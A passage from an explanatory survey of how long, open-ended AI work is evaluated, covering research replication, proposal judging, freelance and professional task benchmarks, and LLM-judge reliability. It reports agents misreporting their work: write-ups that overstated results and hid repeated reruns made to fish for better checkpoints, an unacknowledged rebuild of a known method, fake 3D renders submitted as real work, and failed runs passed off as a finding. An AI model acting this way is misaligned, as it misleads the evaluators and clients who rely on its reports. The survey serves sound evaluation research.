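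Proving a central conjecture is hard, so difficulty alone can't explain why agents do badly at other research. But people had already chosen these questions, and there was a definite way to check the answers. Lean, a proof checker, can't determine whether a proof is interesting or helps anyone understand the subject.

### Splitting a replication into small items

Most machine-learning research cannot be checked automatically the way Lean checks a proof. In 2025, Starace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make up for this with a very detailed rubric. In their benchmark, *PaperBench*, an agent receives one of 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference and must reproduce its main results, writing all the code itself.

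The original authors helped write a rubric for each paper, in the form of a tree. The whole replication is at the top, with the main experiments below it, then the parts of each experiment, and so on down to items that a judge can simply pass or fail. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these items, about 416 per paper. Each score further up the tree is a weighted average of the scores directly below it:

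score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose a rubric grades an experiment on three items: writing the code (weight 2), running it (weight 1) and matching the published result (weight 1). An agent that writes correct code but never gets it to run scores 50% without reproducing anything, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that an agent has confirmed half of a paper's findings. Partial credit still helps developers see progress, and they can also use such rubrics as training targets.

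Grading one attempt by hand could take an expert tens of hours, so the researchers used an LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, at about $66 per paper. They checked the judge by comparing its marks with those people gave, item by item, on several partial replications. Its F1 score, which accounts for both wrongly passed and wrongly failed items, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Random mistakes would largely cancel out over 416 items, but a judge that was generally lenient would still inflate the overall score.

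The best agent at the time, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. The models are now out of date, but the scoring method is still a good example for long tasks. However, it requires a finished paper. The researchers had already chosen the question, found a method that worked and decided which results mattered, so the rubric only had to list them.

### Reinventing a method the agents had not seen

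In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could come up with a method of their own. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, to develop a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

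The agents could try any idea they liked, but the researchers could express the outcome as a number:

share of the human gain = (agent's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline)

For example, if the baseline scored 50 points and SDPO scored 60, a method that scored 53.5 would have achieved 35% of the human gain. Assessed generously, Sol's method achieved 35%, but it also made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains outside the task, Sol's share dropped to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. That may understate what the model could do, because Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

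Both models' write-ups implied success. They described the models' own techniques in detail, although these had little effect, and barely mentioned the existing work the models had drawn on. Owen and Bye found nothing directly untrue in the write-ups, but a referee who had only the write-up could easily have taken it for a modest but real contribution. The comparison with SDPO made that mistake much harder, because a convincing description of a technique does not raise its score.

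But the agents had also raised their scores without improving the technique, by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best results. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method hasn't changed. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its reruns at all. The researchers had to check the agents' work in detail to exclude these gains, so the score was useful only with a record of how each agent had obtained it.

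Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better but still fell short of SDPO. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both appeared to remember details of it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it, and it searched the starting code for the name. Its score therefore doesn't show that it could have invented the technique.

The newer models' results show that knowing a good idea is not enough to implement it successfully. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments, and Fable 5 failed to match the original result when the researchers gave it the paper.

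A single human method is a narrow basis for comparison. It is also a demanding one, because Epoch AI chose a technique already known to work, and many human researchers with the same budget would probably have failed to match it too. The test will also need a new hidden method for each generation of models, because older papers enter their training data.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions whose answers could not be reduced to one score. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they had an agent write its own paper on the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked the original authors to review the agent's paper. The agent can't find the authors' answer online or reproduce it from training data, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

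The more common approach is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers which ones they are. For instance, one of three manuscripts by an AI system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold of a 2025 workshop. But conference reviewing is unreliable. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will be accepted.

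The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the structure of language models' personas and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect distribution shift for models that make predictions from tables of data, so that users know when new data differ from the data the model learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with six days, $3,000 for its usage fees, GPU credits and full web access. The table shows the authors' scores.

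| Criterion | Personas | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People intervened only to repair a bug in the scaffold, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

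Both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. For example, if a quick test has only a 30% chance of detecting an idea that works, an agent that drops every idea that fails its test will discard a working idea 70% of the time.

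The agent working on distribution shift rejected six approaches to building a detector in its first 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it instead wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that every other signal would fail. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, one of its reviewers, found its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000 budgets.

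The agents could also request AI reviews of their drafts from a subagent and three outside tools. The subagent never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than redesigning the research. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

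The subagent's reviews don't show that it could replace the human reviewers. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. They could test whether the subagent's reviews are good enough by giving it the original authors' papers mixed with weaker ones.

The agents gave up their more marketable claims in favour of negative findings, and the researchers found no significant cheating. The models in Epoch AI's test, by contrast, oversold their results. The two studies used different models and instructions, so we can't tell why the behaviour differed.

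To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the researchers repeated the distribution-shift task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Sol improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset with a natural shift, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced an underpowered negative result.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some of the researchers who designed the study also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But bias can't explain all of the papers' flaws. Both exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and the personas paper had no figures in its main text, while the human researchers' own paper had 15.

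The comparison with human researchers is also imperfect. The original papers took months, and a human team with six days might have failed too, but it could have admitted that, while the agents had to submit a paper whatever they found. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the agents left much of their budget unused. The study is good evidence that these agents could not turn a research question into a strong paper on their own, but weaker evidence about how useful they would be to a researcher who chose the direction and kept them from giving up too soon.

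### Choosing between research proposals

A model's judgment of an untested idea is harder to score because there are no results to check it against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher will prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

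Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test doesn't cover. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about, and treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

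The human figure of 77% is higher than it would be on ordinary pairs because it applies to pairs that somebody considered clear-cut. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on only 53% of their preferences between proposals for the same question, hardly better than chance. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 correct answers, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model predicts that person's taste.

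With 92 pairs, the uncertainty is wide. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent pairs is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) = 0.051

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be between 50% and 70%. The human estimate excludes seven ties, leaving 85 pairs, and its interval runs from about 68% to 86%. The 17-point difference could therefore be as small as 4 points or as large as 31. These ranges are too narrow because the pairs are not independent, as they reuse 50 proposals, some of which appear in ten pairs.

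Fable 5's result also calls for caution because it was the best of 19 models. If 19 judges guessed independently on 92 pairs, the highest score would average about 60%, so Fable 5's result is weak evidence that it can judge proposals at all. The best sign that it can is that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it improved similarly when it scored proposals one at a time.

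The other 18 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than chance, and the lowest score was about 41%. On 92 pairs, any score between about 40% and 60% is compatible with guessing, so a score slightly below 50% doesn't show that a model is worse than chance.

Baig and colleagues found two causes of the models' mistakes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three correct answers.

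A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, a total of ten minutes per proposal. More time would probably have prevented some of their disagreements. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about earlier work.

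But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% came from different views about how much weight to give importance, novelty and feasibility. Running the proposed experiments could settle some of the disagreements about expectations, though each proposal describes a project of about four months.

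## Paid professional projects judged by clients and experts

Employers and clients judge long, open-ended work whenever they decide whether to use a report or pay a freelancer's invoice. Two benchmarks from October 2025 use this kind of work, but they produced very different results for GPT-5. It beat a professional's work in 39% of comparisons on OpenAI's GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI.

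### Tasks from 44 occupations

The *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector, it includes up to five occupations with the highest total wages among those that consist mainly of computer work. People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote the tasks based on their own past work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable made by a professional, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or video.

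The full set has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI published 220 of them and used the same 220 for its main results. The experts estimated that half of the published tasks take a professional five hours or less, and that the longest takes 100 hours.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that choosing a benchmark's fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because AI affects the economy so unevenly. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. That makes sense for tracking the best models, but less so for estimating how much ordinary office work AI can do.

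### Comparing deliverables blind

GDPval's graders work in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task. They read the request and the files, then rank two or more unlabelled deliverables. One comparison takes more than an hour on average. OpenAI collected three deliverables per task from each model and had three graders judge each one. That adds up to 1,980 comparisons per model, which would take one person about a year of full-time work.

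The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models. Graders rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as the professional's or better, compared with 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o, which is a year older. All these models are now well out of date, so the percentages are not a guide to what current models can do.

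Claude's strength was appearance, such as page layout, while GPT-5's was accuracy. A single overall preference combines the two, so a better-looking report can beat a more accurate one. Formatting affected the results, since GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when the researchers gave it a prompt that made it inspect its files for visual faults.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader to make the same comparisons. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.32 for the grader and 0.42 for a second expert. The grader is therefore a fairly good substitute for another expert, but mostly because experts often disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders, and the automated one can't score every task.

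### Work that loses but is still usable

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. The experts rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. They thought another 23% were better than the professional's. The remaining 48% or so were "acceptable but subpar".

This makes a large difference to how useful the model is. The paper estimates the time a professional would need if they tried the model once, checked the result, and did the task themselves whenever the model's version was worse than a person's:

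expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the time to review its work, w is its win rate, and H is the time the professional would need alone. For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes, R is 109 minutes and H is 404 minutes, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. GPT-5 works about 90 times as fast as the professional but saves only 11% of the professional's time. With GPT-4o, the professional would have been better off working alone.

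But under the formula, the professional discards every losing deliverable, including the acceptable ones. If 29% of losses were unusable and every win was usable, the professional would redo only about 18% of tasks, and the expected time would fall to 186 minutes, less than half of 404.

The assumption that every win was usable may be too generous, because the second group of experts reviewed only the deliverables that lost. A deliverable could have won despite a dangerous mistake, and no one would have recorded how serious the mistake was. The researchers also note that their estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

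### Complete freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects instead of commissioning tasks. They paid freelancers on Upwork an average of $41 for samples of past jobs, and added some projects from elsewhere. Each of the 240 projects in the index has a written brief, the input files, the professional's deliverable, and the professional's reported time and price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

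The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, animation, game development and audio production. The researchers left out work that needs conversation with the client or a team, and work that evaluators couldn't easily assess on a website, such as back-end programming. Excluding back-end programming probably lowers the scores a little, since programming is one of the things models do best.

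Evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. No client pays for the AI's work, so the evaluators are predicting what a client would do. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a deliverable could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

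Three evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides whether it passes. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluations took 11.4 minutes on average, far less than a GDPval comparison, although the projects were longer. Some failures are obvious, such as a video that was supposed to last eight minutes but ended after eight seconds. Checking that a good-looking building plan has no serious mistakes takes much longer, so evaluations will have to get longer as the work improves.

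The paper reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but they rejected nearly every deliverable, so much of that agreement could be chance. If each evaluator accepted 5% of deliverables, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.41. At 3%, it would be only 0.04. The evaluators may therefore have disagreed about many of the few deliverables that anyone accepted. The main result hardly depends on those deliverables, because most of the work was clearly unacceptable.

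### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The first six agents all scored below 3%. The best, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the set's total value, so they were mostly cheaper jobs. Agents did well on some sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts. In the rest, the most common faults were poor quality (46% of deliverables) and missing parts (36%). About 18% had corrupted or unusable files.

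Scores have risen considerably since then. The table combines the first results with those in the Center for AI Safety's 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Agent or model | Reported | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 2025 | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 2.1% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 2.1% |
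| Manus | 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 15.8% |

Fable 5's lead is large enough to be meaningful. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are about five projects apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All three are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models of late 2026.

The scaffold changed along with the models. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, describes a second agent that plays a demanding client. It opens the files, checks them against the brief and sends them back for revision until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, and the other two models up to $50. The $150 cap is close to the $200 that a freelancer charged for the median project, so an accepted deliverable may not save much money on small jobs.

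### An automated judge that accepted too much

The Center for AI Safety also tested whether a model could replace its evaluators. According to 新智元, an automated judge calibrated on older models' work ranked the new models in roughly the right order, but it overstated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its 3D model. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model and examining its shape.

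When most work is unacceptable, a judge can have high accuracy and still get the automation rate badly wrong. GPT-5.5's rate of 6.3% is 15 acceptable projects out of 240. A judge that accepted those 15 and also 29 of the 225 bad ones would be correct on 88% of projects but would report an automation rate of 18%. GDPval is less exposed to this problem because its wins and losses are closer to even, so mistakes in one direction can offset mistakes in the other.

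### One deliverable under both rules

The two scoring rules can disagree. Suppose a woman turning a shop into a café pays $800 for a floor plan, four 3D views and a furniture list, which her builder will work from. A professional's version is correct but plain, with grey views and a bare list. An AI agent's version has attractive, realistic views and a list with suppliers and prices, but its plan puts the counter in front of the only emergency exit.

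Three architects compare the two versions, as in GDPval, and all of them notice the counter. Two prefer the AI's version, because moving a counter takes an hour and making views of that quality takes days. The third prefers the professional's because it is safe to build. The AI's version wins two of three comparisons, so the model scores 67% on this task, and that score is included in its average.

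The same architects then apply the Remote Labor Index's rule. The client can't give the plan to her builder, so all three refuse it, and the project counts as a failure. Their assessment of the work hasn't changed, but only the first rule lets good views compensate for a bad plan.

The rules can also disagree the other way. If the agent had put the counter in the right place but made slightly duller views than the professional's, all three architects might prefer the professional's version, giving the agent a score of 0%. But the client would still have everything she asked for, so the work could pass under the Remote Labor Index, where a deliverable passes if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it.

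### Why the two benchmarks disagree

GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval but only 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, and the difference must come largely from the work itself, not from acceptance being a stricter standard than preference. In the second look at GPT-5's GDPval losses, about half were acceptable though weaker than the professional's work. GPT-5 would therefore probably have scored higher on GDPval if graders had only asked whether its work was usable.

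The need for completeness probably explains much of the difference. Most GDPval tasks ask for a single file, while a freelance project often has several parts that must all be present and match one another. One common fault in the index was a house whose appearance changed between views. If an agent has an independent 70% chance of getting each part right, it will complete 70% of one-part tasks but only about 17% of five-part projects.

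Both benchmarks include images, video and design files, but the index has far more projects where an agent has to see, hear or operate what it has made. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often failed to notice and fix faults in architecture, games and websites because of this requirement. They describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web research, where models were already strong.

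The evidence on whether longer tasks are harder for AI is mixed. In GDPval, models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer. But 新智元 reports that in the Remote Labor Index, the time a person needs for a project did not predict how hard it was for AI. A short animation may be harder for an agent than a long report, so the type of work may explain more of the difference than length does.

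Context probably explains little, because both benchmarks supply what the agent needs. GDPval's requests specify where to find data and how to format the result, and the index's briefs contain enough information to finish the job. When the researchers cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. In an ordinary workplace, people often have to find out for themselves what a task requires, so both benchmarks may overstate how well a model would do there.

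### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, which requires the models to gather some of this context. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task has a rubric with the standards Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

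Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected or returned all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met mainly the easier criteria, so the score doesn't mean they can do 65% of the job. They were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who read only its conclusions could have believed them.

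Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. The six included the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index.

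Requiring work to meet every criterion is a demanding standard, because a worker who rarely misses any one criterion may still miss at least one on most tasks. Epoch's employees presumably also have work sent back for revision, as programmers do when maintainers ask for changes, so it would help to know how the employees' first drafts score on the same rubrics.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will always look unready on the remaining ones, even as they take over more of the staff's work.

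## Why automated scoring falls short, and where it works

The table compares the cases by the length of the work, what anyone can check objectively, and how closely people and automated judges agreed.

| Work and study | Length | What can be checked | People | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published novels, Yang and Jin | 121,000 tokens on average | Facts of the plot | Hundreds of ratings per book, averaged | Tau 0.15 for GPT-4o, 0.28 for a trained judge |
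| AI-written novels, University of Maryland | Whole books | Contradictions, repeated phrases | Reviews and comments | No figure |
| Short stories, Tutone and colleagues | 200 to 500 words | Very little | About two ratings per story | Tau 0.23 for overall creativity |
| Role-play, Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Over 100 rounds | Refusals | One rater | Kappa 0.96 for refusals, 0.12 for general instructions |
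| Turing test, Jones and Bergen; Hager and colleagues | 5 minutes | Which speaker was human | Right on 55% of pairs | GPTZero right on 89% |
| Software patches, METR | About 17 lines | Whether tests pass | Accepted 68% of human patches already merged | People accepted 39% of AI patches that passed the tests |
| Research papers, Kirgis and colleagues | 6 days | Whether the code runs | Rejected both papers | Recommended neither paper |
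| Research proposals, Baig and colleagues | Plans for about 4 months' work | Nothing before the experiments | Right on 77% of clear-cut pairs | Right on 60%, for the best of 19 models |
| Professional tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues | Half take 5 hours or less | Some facts and figures | Agreed 71% of the time | Agreed with people 66% of the time |
| Freelance projects, Mazeika and colleagues | Median 11.5 hours | Missing or corrupted files | Agreed 94.4% of the time, mostly on rejections | Overstated two newer models' success about 2.5 to 3 times |

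The last two columns mix several measures, so we can't rank the rows against one another. But task length alone clearly doesn't explain the results. One LLM judge did badly on stories of a page or two, while another came within five percentage points of a second expert on tasks that take hours. The kind of decision matters more. In the role-play study, the same judge agreed with a person almost perfectly about refusals, but barely above chance about which of two answers was better.

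### Faults that are hard for a judge to detect

With an answer key, a judge only has to compare each response to the correct answer. When GPT-4o had the correct answers, it graded answers to factual questions about novels almost exactly as researchers did, but its ratings of whole novels barely followed readers' opinions. Novels, role-play and research proposals have no answer key, so the judge has to use its own standard of quality. Software tests are a partial key, because they check what a function returns but not whether a maintainer would want the code.

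Some qualities, such as the repetition in AutoFiction's novels or a character's gradual loss of voice, belong to the whole work. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) measured how much harder it is to succeed across a whole conversation than on a single request. It tested nine models as assistants that look things up with online tools. A simulated user made a vague request, answered the assistant's questions, then made two more requests that built on the conversation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fulfilled 69.6% of individual requests but all three in only 39.8% of conversations. The automated judge received only the tool results for the current request, so it could mark down an assistant for reusing a fact it had looked up earlier.

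Other criteria become clear only when someone reads the work. The Remote Labor Index abandoned detailed rubrics because work could satisfy the items and still look unprofessional, and METR's maintainers rejected patches for faults that no test covered.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in academic writing. The researchers removed one section, such as the introduction, from a published paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. A model also generated a rubric for each section, and the replacement outscored the original every time. The rubrics were mostly checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results, so they rewarded an introduction that tried to include everything. They gave the human authors no credit for deliberately leaving much of that material out.

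### Judges' habits and readers' tastes

Judges without a rubric also preferred the models' sections in that experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol served as both writers and judges, and the judges chose the model's version over the human author's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing of writer and judge.

This resembles the short-story study, where a Llama judge favoured stories by other companies' models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research linking such preferences to how familiar a text is to the judge, not only to whether the judge's own model wrote it. A judge from another company may therefore still have this bias. AutoFiction has the same problem when models review novels written in a style similar to their own.

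People also disagree in ways that a better automated judge can't resolve. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with the ratings of two groups of people. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

The crowdworkers weren't just rating carelessly, since their combined ratings were reliable. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did, and making the judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. The experts and crowdworkers apparently valued different things, so a judge's "agreement with humans" depends on which humans the researchers ask. Expert and general readers also preferred different writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of literary excerpts.

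The comparison can also favour the judge if researchers compare its ratings with people's pooled ratings but compare each person's ratings with those of other individuals. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) also compares the judge with each person separately, as one more rater, which is a fairer test.

### Ranking systems and judging single works

A judge can be unreliable on individual works and still rank the systems that produced them reasonably well. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) turned the problems in SWE-bench Verified into conversations. A simulated user opens with a vague request, and the coding agent has to ask for the missing details. The study tested 12 systems, combining four models with three scaffolds.

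Besides running the usual tests, they had an LLM judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B, rate each conversation from 1 to 3 on naturalness and coherence. Naturalness is how easy the agent is to understand and talk to, and coherence is whether its messages follow logically and lead towards a solution. GPT-5 mini classified whether each of the agent's messages asked for information. The table shows how well these judgements matched people's.

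| Judgement | Cohen's kappa | System pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a message asks for information | 0.87 | – |
| Naturalness of the conversation | 0.70 | 42 of 42 |
| Coherence of the conversation | 0.51 | 43 of 51 |

For naturalness and coherence, kappa is weighted so that larger disagreements count more. Agreement was highest on a narrow question about one message and lowest on the logic of a whole conversation. Even so, the coherence judge ranked 84.3% of system pairs in the same order as people did. That figure is high partly because King and Flanigan counted only pairs whose human ratings differed significantly, which excluded 15 of the 66 coherence pairs, probably the hardest to rank.

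Averaging explains much of the rest. Suppose one system's works are truly 0.5 points better than another's, and the judge's score for each work has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5. The chance that the judge's averages put the systems in the right order is:

P(right order) = Φ((d − b) / (s√(2/n)))

Here d is the true difference, s is the standard deviation of the error, n is the number of works per system, and b is any fixed bias towards the weaker system. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The next table compares an unbiased judge with one that always gives the weaker system an extra point.

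| Works per system | No bias | Bias of 1.0 towards the weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 41% |
| 5 | 70% | 30% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

An unbiased judge that is little better than a coin toss on one pair of works becomes very reliable when it compares a hundred works from each system. But if bias makes the judge favor the worse system on average, a larger sample makes it more likely to choose that system.

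A scoring method that overrates two systems equally still ranks them correctly, but uneven bias can change the ranking. METR's results suggest that software tests overrate some systems more than others. GPT-5 had a slightly longer time horizon than Claude Opus 4 when success meant passing tests, but a shorter one when maintainers judged success, though these estimates are rough.

Averages are also little help to someone who needs a verdict on one novel or one patch. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models each judge's vote as a mixture of bias and random noise, then estimates how far to trust a panel's decision on a particular case.

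### The cost of a large enough sample

Generating a hundred works per system is easy for short conversations but expensive for novels. At AutoFiction's prices, a hundred novels would cost $12,000 to $25,000 per system, not including the cost of reading them. Studies of long work therefore tend to be small. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, for example, worked on only two research questions.

*From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of generating stories of 20 and 100 pages, with five stories for each method and length. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, listed criticisms of each story and scored it out of 100. The researchers' own system, Magnet, did best on both measures.

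However, the two measures gave conflicting results for the other methods. For 20-page stories, a system called StoryBox received about half as many criticisms per story as a single model writing alone (105 against 208), but its average score was slightly lower (76.0 against 76.8). With five stories per method, the difference in scores could be chance. But the same judges found about twice as many faults in the single model's stories without scoring them lower, so at least one of the measures is a poor guide to quality.

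The researchers also checked samples of the judges' criticisms and scores against the stories, and considered 81% to 85% of them justified. They assessed the judges' reasoning but didn't score the stories independently, so the check doesn't show whether people would have given similar scores or found the same faults.

### A rubric that measures something else

*ToolTurns* tested each model in 2,620 conversations, which was a large enough sample. An LLM judge decided whether the assistant had fulfilled each request. It also scored each conversation using a rubric that covered correctness, consistency, relevance, efficiency and adaptability. The table shows three of the nine models.

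| Model | Rubric score | Rank | Requests fulfilled | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.817 | 1 | 56.3% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.809 | 2 | 69.6% | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 | 7 | 67.9% | 2 |

The two rankings of the nine models had a Spearman correlation of only 0.23. Nine models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely, but the 13-point gap in requests fulfilled between GPT-5.4-mini and Opus 4.8 is far too large to be due to chance.

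GPT-5.4-mini did well on the rubric partly because it made the fewest tool calls and scored highest for efficiency. Correctness had the largest weight, but the models differed more in efficiency, so efficiency affected their ranking more. An assistant that makes a few sensible calls and writes a fluent answer can score well without giving the user what they asked for.

Both measures came from an LLM judge rather than people. The judge agreed with people more about whether the assistant had fulfilled a request (kappa 0.68) than about the quality of the conversation (0.53). Evaluators who want to know whether an assistant fulfills requests should therefore measure that directly.

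### Where LLM judges come close to people

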